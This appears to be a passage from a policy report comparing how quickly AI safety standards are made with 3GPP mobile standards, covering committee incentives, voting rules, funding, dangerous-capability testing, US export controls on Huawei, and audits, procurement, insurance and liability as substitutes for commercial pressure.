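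The article also says that industry members of working groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose. It offers no direct evidence that they did so in JTC 21, and the known causes of delay there, such as the shortage of experts, don't depend on their having done so. But its account of who is harmed by delay is persuasive. 3GPP's own members lose sales when it is late, whereas much of the harm from a late standard on error rates falls on people who aren't on the committee.

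### ISO/IEC and NIST

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the IEC run jointly. It has 45 participating countries and has published many documents, including some on transparency, auditing and testing of AI systems, but it has trouble keeping up with the field. SC 42 issued its basic vocabulary of AI in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. National bodies didn't approve an amendment on generative AI until late 2025. By then the committee was planning another amendment, on AI agents, but developers had already been using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to tools for a year.

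Some of this delay is administrative rather than the result of argument. One SC 42 document, a taxonomy of what people need to know about an AI system, was ready in October 2025 but had, in ETUC's words, "suffered important administrative delays". New projects have not become noticeably shorter. ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists work that ISO and others had just started and marks its entries 24 or 36, apparently in months, including 24 for a specification on AI and data about tourist destinations.

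NIST, the American standards agency, has tried to shorten the beginning of the process. For its "zero drafts", it collects views from a wide range of people, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a formal standards body. This could save the committee months of drafting and include the views of people who cannot attend its meetings. The committee still has to reach consensus and hold ballots, though, so the drafts may not save much time overall. In early 2026, NIST also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make agents secure and interoperable.

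### What people inside the process say

Roberts and Ziosi's study is the most detailed account of how formal bodies handle advanced AI. It draws on 50 interviewees chosen for their different positions, including members of formal committees, people from competing consortia, and users of standards in companies and governments. Committee members know the process best, but they have an interest in their own institution getting the work. One interviewee said that some of them see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

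The study concentrates on fairness in large language models. Engineers can measure some kinds of unfairness in older systems that sort people into groups. Under the American four-fifths rule, a hiring method may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 70%, so the method fails the test. But a language model that writes free text has no selection rate. It may also serve thousands of applications, and its developer may update it often.

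Countries disagree about fairness as well. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a standard that followed the four-fifths rule. Committees are used to settling disputes on technical grounds, and several interviewees doubted they could settle this kind. One ISO/IEC report avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

The interviewees also said that some large technology companies pay people to work on standards full time and place experts on several national committees, which helps them influence how each country votes. Civil society experts may manage five hours a week, and one participant thought newcomers needed more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. But several leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, were largely absent. They had no tradition of taking part and little commercial need to. Roberts and Ziosi found them more active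 in newer, faster groups.

The absence of these companies hurts speed as well as quality, because they know the most about the newest systems. Efforts to broaden participation also caused problems. Some new members could attend only occasionally and reopened points on which a group had almost reached consensus, while others did not understand the procedure. 3GPP is less prone to these problems because its large members send many of the same people every year.

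ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, but it has faster routes. For example, an outside organisation can write a specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes are still too slow for AI and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved.

This is why they want formal bodies to keep to established issues and faster groups to write the detailed specifications. Formal standards would mostly cover processes and management, which an auditor can certify. For example, a formal standard might require a company to evaluate its model for certain risks, and the company would use a consortium's benchmark as the test. In 2025, the ISO/IEC committee had formal liaisons with the non-governmental groups MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, but its ties to government AI safety institutes appeared weak.

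EN 18286 fits this recommendation rather well, since it is a management standard and was the first European standard to get through. But the proposal does not settle who would make companies use the faster groups' specifications, and those companies may also be the ones writing them. Fairness may also be an unusually hard case, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present it as representative. A committee might agree sooner on how to protect a model from theft, because countries' values differ less on that.

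### Faster safety documents

Some safety documents have progressed much faster than JTC 21's standards. The clearest example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later. It was about two months late but was ready before the rules it supports began to apply that August. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

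The code was quick partly because it did not need consensus. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They collected comments on successive drafts and decided what to change, so no participant could block the text. The companies also had a reason to take part, since the law would soon bind them with or without a code.

The code lacks several features of a harmonised standard. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity, although the European Commission presents it as a comparable way to show compliance. The code also leaves much of the detail open. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret just one of the code's commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. The report focuses on the measure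 that most needs clarification and gives a detailed checklist for it.

A formal standard could provide more of this detail, but the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026. It wants to test the code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Testing the code before requesting a standard is reasonable under Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour.

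The Frontier Model Forum works with even fewer constraints. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models. In 2025 it published a series of technical reports on how companies assess and respond to dangerous capabilities. Roberts and Ziosi note that documents like these often function much like formal standards. The people who write them have direct experience of the newest models, which many members of a formal committee do not.

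But the reports describe practice among the member companies, and nobody has to follow them. Outsiders have no vote on the text, and no recognised body approves it. A company can therefore cite a report to support what it already does, but a regulator would struggle to use the same report to show that the company had done too little.

Both the formal and informal documents are weak on measurement. At the summit White covered, OECD economist Luis Aranda said that standards "don't tell you how to measure good".

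### How much the incentives explain

The times below compare the AI documents with 3GPP. They do not all measure the same thing, because MCP was drafted privately before its publication, which left no comparable public record.

| Document | Kind | What the time covers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Interoperability | Publication to support from OpenAI | 4 |
| Code of practice | Safety | Start of drafting to final text | 9 |
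| EN 18286 | Safety | Request to adoption | 38 |
| 3GPP Release 20 | Interoperability | Opening to planned end | 39 |
| First 6G release | Interoperability | First workshop to planned end | 58 |

Safety documents do not always take longer than interoperability standards. The code of practice, a safety document, took nine months, while 6G, an interoperability standard, will take almost five years. The number of people who can block a text seems to matter at least as much as the kind of document. One company could publish MCP without asking anybody, and a few appointed experts could finish the code. JTC 21 and 3GPP need broad agreement, and both take more than three years.

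A standard's size also affects how quickly it can move. A small team can build and test an MCP connection in about a day, whereas testing a 6G design takes years of research. A standard on human oversight is shorter than a 3GPP release, but it may be harder to test than an MCP connection or a 6G design because people first have to agree on what good oversight would look like.

There is also a selection effect, because MCP and A2A are well known only because they succeeded. Any company can publish a protocol quickly, but most such protocols attract few users. IBM's lasted about five months as a separate project. A fair average of how fast agent protocols become standards would have to account for the ones that never did.

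The incentive explanation accounts better for adoption. OpenAI and Google adopted a competitor's protocol within five months, without a legal requirement or an audit. According to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, few companies use the international AI standards, although some have begun to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Much of the appeal of EN 18286 comes from the legal presumption it carries.

A smaller comparison, between two safeguards within MCP, holds the authors, procedure and project size constant. The first version let applications and tools connect, but it had no common method for checking whether an application was authorised to use a server. The second version added one four months later. Businesses had a commercial reason to want it, since few would open their files to an agent without such a check. There is less commercial reason to let users refuse an action before the agent takes it,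 because this slows the agent down. Through the November 2025 version, the specification only recommended that a person be able to refuse, and it stated that the protocol could not enforce this.

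## Which features could carry over to AI safety standards

The fourth premise of the argument from 3GPP is that the features behind its pace already exist for AI safety standards or could be created. Some are only rules, which a new body could adopt at its first meeting, and it could buy others. The features that are hardest to reproduce depend on what companies gain from a finished standard.

| 3GPP feature | What it would take | Main difficulty for AI safety |
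|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates with flexible content | A decision | The test left out may be the most important one |
| Staged freezes | A decision | Models change between the stages |
| Voting fallback | A decision | Somebody has to decide who votes |
| Regional options | A decision | An option to skip a safeguard defeats its purpose |
| Permanent support staff | Money | Very little, since a small team is enough |
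| Paid delegates | Money, or a reason for companies to send them | Many experts work for the companies under test |
| Patent income | An incentive | A safety test is unlikely to earn royalties |
| Products that must wait for the standard | An incentive | Companies can sell models without one |

### Rules that a new body could copy

An AI safety standards body could publish a release every December and postpone whatever is not ready, but postponement would be riskier than it is in 3GPP. Phones keep working when a feature misses a release, but if a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons misses one, a company can truthfully claim to meet the current standard without having tested for that danger. The body could reduce this risk by listing the dangers each release does not cover and by keeping an old test in force until its replacement is ready.

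Staged freezes should carry over well because they only divide up the work. A group that has agreed on what to measure will probably waste less time arguing about how to score it.

An AI standards body could easily copy 3GPP's 71% vote, but it would have to decide who gets to vote. In 3GPP, the losers of a vote are mostly companies that can protect their own interests. If AI developers held most of the votes, they could override the people the standard is supposed to protect. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law article in favour of private AI standards, describe a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants. Even when most of these groups object to a proposal, the body could still find consensus because nearly everyone else supports it. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders. That would protect the 15%,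 but it would also give every group a veto, which 3GPP's vote is meant to prevent.

Regional options would work if countries could only add requirements. For example, one country might add a test for election manipulation, which developers that don't sell there could ignore. If a country could also remove a test, developers might point to the weakest national version as proof that they comply.

### What money could buy

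A support team the size of 3GPP's would be cheap. Eighteen people at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $3.6 million a year.

Delegates would cost more. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates in AI. Fifty full-time experts at that salary would cost $40 million a year, which a government or a group of large foundations could afford. They would provide only about a tenth of the time that 3GPP's delegates spend in meetings, but writing a few tests would take much less labour than specifying a whole mobile network.

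The source of the money matters as well as the amount. AI companies could easily pay for the experts, but then the people writing the tests would depend on the companies that have to pass them. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on lessons from other industries, recommends that professional organisations set up funds to give more people access to AI standards. It also suggests that NIST support facilities for checking whether AI standards work.

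Patent income, which may have sped up the first 4G release, is harder to replace. Public funding could pay for the engineers, but they would not earn more by finishing sooner. Auditors and testing laboratories might supply some of the motive to finish quickly, since they can sell more services once a common test exists. But they would also benefit from an unnecessarily complicated test.

It is less clear whether AI tools could save labour. There is little direct evidence that they shorten the drafting of standards, and drafting is often not the slowest step. The European standard EN 18286 took another year to gain legal force after its working group had agreed on the text. AI could help a committee sort hundreds of comments or find contradictions between documents. But it would also make documents easier to write, so committees could receive more of them, and 3GPP's groups already did not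 get to 15% of the contributions they received when people wrote them all without AI.

### Models that ship without a standard

Mobile operators wait for a stable specification, but an AI developer can release a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals, and it doesn't lose sales for lack of a common standard. The standards body therefore has to keep up with the pace at which developers release models.

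Suppose a body had published a standard for testing dangerous capabilities in December 2025 and planned to replace it a year later. If it divided the work as 3GPP does, its calendar for 2026 might have looked like this:

| Date | Step | What the members settle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The old release takes effect and work on the new one begins | Which tests to attempt, and who manages each |
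| March 2026 | Stage 1 freeze | The dangers to test for, such as breaking into computer networks |
| June 2026 | Stage 2 freeze | The tasks, the tools that the model may use and the people to compare it with |
| September 2026 | Stage 3 freeze | Exact instructions, number of attempts, scoring and the form of the report |
| December 2026 | The test software freezes and the new release replaces the old one | Corrections only |

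This schedule is demanding, since 3GPP has allowed 24 months between the stage 1 freeze and the end of its first 6G release, while this body would have nine months. If each release needed 3GPP's usual 39 months of work and the body still published every year, it would have about three releases in progress at once (39 ÷ 12). It could also keep each release small.

At least nine frontier models appeared between December 2025 and 5 December 2026, while the old release would have been in force. The count covers only four American developers and leaves out cheaper versions of their models.

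- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an earlier version of Claude Fable had both contributed to published research by the end of July.
- Outside researchers had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon by the end of October.
- Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October.
- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.
- The research group Epoch AI had scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November.

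That is one new model about every six weeks. At least three of the nine arrived after the new release's stage 3 freeze in September, so members could not have tried the final procedure on them before the freeze. The old release would have been further behind, because on the same calendar members would have settled the design of its tests in June 2025, eighteen months before the replacement.

A good test, such as one of whether a model can break into a network, may work on several generations of models. It stops being useful when its tasks become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, or when models gain abilities that nobody thought to test.

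The body could deal with the first problem by freezing the procedure once a year and replacing the tasks every three months. 3GPP already corrects frozen specifications when an error is serious enough, and the AI body could treat a task that most new models solve as such an error. About two of the nine models would then have appeared between task updates. The second problem needs new tests, which would still have to wait for the next release.

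Another weakness of the calendar is that it doesn't require companies to test a model before releasing it. A company could release a model in October, test it in December and still claim to follow the standard. Companies can also use a model internally before releasing it, so a test at release may come too late for some dangers.

### How ready the tests are

Laboratories test a phone's transmitter by measuring the power in each frequency band with calibrated instruments. Companies may argue for months about the limit, as 3GPP's members did in 2012, but they have much less reason to dispute the measurements.

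AI has few measurements like this. In 2022, Narayanan and colleagues held workshops to compare AI with five other fields, including medical devices and banking. Their report gives two main reasons why AI standards had been slow to emerge. People did not agree on what AI was, which made it hard to develop accepted measures. AI also changed quickly and had very different uses, so a standard for one kind of system might not last long or apply to many others.

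Suppose a test measures whether a model helps an untrained person plan a biological attack. The testers might give one group the model and another group only a search engine, then compare the plans. The result depends on how much biology the participants know, how long they have, and whether the testers have switched off the model's safeguards, so two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. The members can settle these details in stages 2 and 3. They also have to decide how much extra help is too much, which they can't determine by experiment. Mueller and Yoo make a similar point about tests for bias, which require a judgment about how much risk of discrimination to accept.

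Rare behaviour is another problem. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance that 100 independent attempts will miss it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905, or about 90%.

The testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

Some lawmakers have used computing power as a proxy for danger because developers can count it fairly precisely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a threshold of 10²⁶. Mueller and Yoo object that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training, although some analysts dispute estimates of its cost. Newer methods also improve a model by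 using more computing power when it answers, which the training figure doesn't include. Training computation is therefore a rather poor guide to danger, even though it is the measurement that comes closest to the precision of a radio test.

Some AI standards don't have to wait for better science. Mueller and Yoo list several candidates, including common formats for disclosing how a developer built and tested a model and a common way to report flaws. These two are closer to interoperability standards, because other companies have to read the disclosures and act on the reports. A new body could include them in its first yearly release and keep the harder tests as study items until the methods are reliable.

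Standardising too early is also risky. Narayanan and colleagues recommend retesting systems as they change, and Mueller and Yoo warn that an unproven standard may give only an illusion of safety. They cite the network standards of the 1980s that ISO planned carefully in advance and made too complicated to use. The IETF's rival standards won partly because the IETF asked for working software before it approved a standard. A safety body could likewise require several laboratories to run a test on the same models and get similar results before the stage 3 freeze.

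### Huawei and the US export rules

3GPP also needs companies from rival countries to discuss technology with each other. Huawei is the hardest case, because the US government restricts trade with it as a threat to national security, but American companies still need to write mobile standards with it.

In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to send Huawei anything the export rules covered, including technical information an engineer might share in a standards meeting. BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) describes how the agency accommodated standards work over the next five years.

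| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Six days after listing Huawei, BIS issues a temporary licence that covers work on 5G standards |
| June 2020 | A lasting rule allows companies to share some low-level technology with Huawei in standards organisations |
| September 2022 | BIS extends this to many other listed companies and to certain encryption technology |
| July 2024 | BIS extends it to all listed companies, and to standards with which compliance is mandatory |

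The early rules did some harm. *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, a summary of the 2022 change by the Washington think tank CSIS, says American companies worried that they might break the law by accident if Huawei's representatives were present. BIS acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies. Many worried about other Chinese companies on the list, which the 2020 rule did not cover. Some bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

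Much of this evidence comes from comments by American industry, which wanted looser rules. The restrictions did not stop 3GPP, which completed Release 16 in July 2020, fourteen months after BIS added Huawei to the Entity List. But 3GPP was already partway through its 5G work, and American companies were already selling 5G. A new AI body would have no past releases and less to lose if some members left.

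The exemption appears to be still in force in December 2026. Its official text, in BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*, was current in June 2025, and Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*, a guide for open-source developers, treats the July 2024 rule as the latest. A company needs no licence to share technology or software if it meets all of these conditions:

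1. The company shares it in order to develop, revise or apply a standard, which includes checking whether products conform.
2. The technology is not on the US control list, or falls into one of a few permitted categories, such as certain encryption technology.
3. The standard is public, or the participants intend to publish it.

Another rule could make ordinary dealings with Chinese companies harder. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by those it had already listed, then suspended the change for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it probably won't affect technology that meets the three conditions, because the export rules no longer cover that technology. But it could make lawyers nervous about anything else a delegate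 might say.

Outside standards work, the US has not become more lenient. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for sending sensors and software to Huawei without a licence (BIS, 2026). The same month, the FCC moved to extend its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover*). An American engineer may therefore explain a radio design to Huawei in a 3GPP meeting, although Huawei can't sell the finished equipment in the United States.

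The exemption would cover much of the work on AI safety standards, including those made compulsory by law. But the publication condition is a problem for dangerous-capability tests. If a standards body publishes its test questions about biological weapons, developers can train models on the answers, and the questions might help an attacker. The body could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret, but it is unclear whether companies could then share the questions with a listed Chinese company without a licence.

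The newest controls might also restrict joint testing. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop Chinese firms from getting round the limits on chip sales by renting computing power abroad. A shared laboratory that let a Chinese developer run large tests on such chips might need a licence. Each country could instead test its own models and exchange the results, but this would require more trust.

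### Whether rivals need the same standard

The export rules show that the US government will make exceptions for standards work when staying away would hurt American companies. BIS argued in 2024 that losing influence over standards was a greater threat to national security than the limited technology American companies would share. That argument depends on everyone having to use the same standard. As Mueller and Yoo point out, an AI system can meet one country's requirements without affecting systems elsewhere, so the United States and China could more easily write separate AI standards than separate mobile ones.

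Even in mobile telecoms, governments are forming smaller groups. In July 2026 the US government launched an initiative to coordinate 6G development with its partners (Chen, *US rallies global partners on 6G as competition with China intensifies*, 2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网, citing Politico, lists 24 partner governments, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, in *美国拉24国搞6G“小圈子”抱团围堵，中国手握这张牌* (2026). According to the article, American officials consider this cooperation essential for shaping technical standards before the 2027 radio conference in Shanghai.

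Beijing Review, a Chinese state weekly, replied that no small coalition could dictate 6G standards. 闫 (2026), in *Competition in the age of 6G*, adds that splitting the world into rival standards would raise costs and slow innovation. This argument benefits the Chinese government, but it is fairly strong for 6G because equipment makers gain from a single world market. It is weaker for AI safety, because a group of friendly countries could agree on a test and apply it to models sold in their own markets. They would probably agree sooner than a group that included China. But the test would not cover models that Chinese developers sell elsewhere, and it might look like a trade barrier.

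Government involvement can also slow down a private body. Mueller and Yoo cite a Wall Street Journal report that, in a 3GPP election with a Huawei candidate, representatives of other Chinese companies had to record proof of how they voted. They suggest giving governments a formal advisory role without a vote, so that they have less reason to work through companies. In *Small yards, big tents*, Kerry (2024) writes that the United States, the EU and China have all made standards part of their AI strategies, and warns that governments can damage the research-driven process they want to influence. At a roundtable Kerry describes, more than 40% of participants chose international standards, out of six channels, as the place where cooperation on AI was most needed, so there is some demand for working on standards together, at least among people who attend such meetings.

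### Replacing the missing incentive

Since AI companies don't lose sales when a safety standard is late, they would need another reason to finish it on time. Several laws and commercial practices could provide one, but each could also encourage delay, depending on the details.

| Substitute | It rewards a finished standard if | It rewards delay if |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | The standard is the cheapest way to meet a fixed legal deadline | The legal duty waits for the standard |
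| Audit duty | Auditors would otherwise use costly tests of their own | Auditors accept whatever the company does |
| Published safety frameworks | Customers or regulators compare them with a common standard | The company's own rules are looser |
| Procurement | Buyers demand the current release | Buyers accept the seller's own assurance |
| Insurance | Passing the tests lowers the premium | Insurers charge everyone the same |
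| Liability | Following the standard helps a company in court | The company expects to fall short of it |

Legal recognition of a standard can push companies to finish it sooner if the law takes effect on a fixed date. Suppose following a standard would cost a company €2 million a month. If the law takes effect only when the standard is ready, each month of delay saves the company €2 million. If the law takes effect on a fixed date and proving compliance without a standard costs €3 million a month, each month of delay after that date costs the company an extra €1 million. The EU weakened this pressure when it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

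#### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours.

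These laws let each company write its own framework, so they create little direct demand for a common standard. A company with a loose framework may prefer to have no common standard. But publication makes the frameworks easier to compare, and a standards body could start from what several of them share. Publication also makes broken promises easier to spot. Mueller and Yoo note that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that misrepresent their AI systems, including, perhaps, those that falsely claim to follow a standard.

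The fines alone are unlikely to change much. The RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above the threshold.

Illinois's SB 315 could create more demand for a common standard. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, even if no common test exists by then. Auditors who have to design their own tests will probably charge more, and a developer that changes auditors may get a different result. Auditors and developers would then both have a reason to want a standard soon.

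A body that followed the yearly calendar above could start in January 2027 and finish in December, just before the audits begin. If it took 38 months, as EN 18286 did, it would finish in March 2030, after two full years of audits. By then the auditors might have settled on their own methods, which could be a good starting point for a standard or an obstacle to one. The need for a standard also depends heavily on how demanding the audits are. If an auditor only has to confirm that a company followed its own framework, neither side needs a common test.

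#### Buyers, insurers and courts

Procurement is probably the most direct way to reward speed. If a government buys only models that have passed the tests in the current release of a safety standard, a developer with an untested model loses orders, much as an equipment maker does when a mobile specification is late. Developers would therefore want the release to appear on time and to contain tests they could pass. Because AI has many kinds of customers, several large buyers would have to ask for the same tests.

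An insurer could offer a lower premium to companies that pass the standard's test. In the earlier example of two firms deciding on a safeguard, a discount worth more than 1 would make each firm install it. But insurers need to know whether companies that pass cause fewer losses, and very severe accidents are too rare to provide much data. A test that changes every year makes the comparison even harder. Frequent releases, which help the standard keep up with new models, could therefore make it less useful to insurers.

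Liability can give companies a reason to support a standard or to resist it. According to Mueller and Yoo, an American court may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a company took reasonable care. A careful company therefore gains from having a standard. But an injured person's lawyer can also use the standard to show that a company did less than its competitors. A company that expects to fall short has a reason to delay or weaken the standard, and consensus rules give it a chance to do so.

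Fixed audit dates, pressure from large buyers and legal liability would probably work better together than any one of them alone. A fixed audit date discourages delay, and large buyers can make passing the audit worthwhile. Liability adds a penalty for companies that ignore the standard and then cause harm. Even together, these measures would not recreate the situation in mobile telecoms, where almost every member wants the product on sale and nobody has to force them to use the specification.

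### Private standards or regulation

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards bodies can adapt to AI faster than regulators can. Regulators often have to publish a proposal, collect comments and study its effects before they can adopt a rule, and may have to repeat these steps to change it. They also learn about new technology later than the people who build it. When ChatGPT appeared, European lawmakers had spent more than a year on a draft AI Act designed for systems with a single purpose, and they had to rewrite much of it.

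Speakers at Narayanan and colleagues' workshops said that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, can take 10 to 12 years to make a rule. People can also leave a slow private standards body and start another, which companies can't do with a regulator. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, frustrated with the pace of the Internet Engineering Task Force, founded the World Wide Web Consortium with other browser developers, and it became the main body for web standards.

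Consensus standards have a less favourable record in AI. The EU has had its AI Act since 2024 but still lacks most of the supporting standards. By contrast, the Commission's experts finished the code of practice quickly because they did not need consensus. Mueller and Yoo's comparison is therefore strongest when the regulator is like OSHA, which must complete many required steps and is often challenged in court.

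They concede several weaknesses of private standards. A body that moves too early may standardise methods that don't work. Large companies can dominate the process because they have more experts and more time. Shorter comment periods and majority votes save time, but the losing side may stop seeing the result as legitimate. Companies also have little commercial reason to adopt some safety standards, such as those against algorithmic bias.

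Critics doubt that companies will bind themselves to anything costly. They expect voluntary standards to become another form of "ethics washing", in which companies avoid regulation by professing good intentions. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies will adopt serious standards to avoid stricter laws, citing a study of corporate environmental policy that found such an effect. They also think a company would damage its reputation by leaving an open standards body for a more lenient one.

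The reply works only if the threat of regulation is believable. Mueller and Yoo describe growing hostility to federal regulators under the second Trump administration and see it as a reason to prefer private standards, which need fewer officials. But the same hostility makes federal regulation less likely, so companies have less to fear if their standards are weak. The state laws restore some of the threat while they stay in force.

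Another objection is that standards are better at raising the minimum than at restraining the leading developer, because they usually spread the best existing practice to everyone else. The leader's newest model may have dangers that nobody else has seen. If compliance takes time, a voluntary standard might even slow down careful developers and give careless ones an advantage. An audit duty like Illinois's reduces this problem because it applies to every large frontier developer, including those that would never have volunteered.
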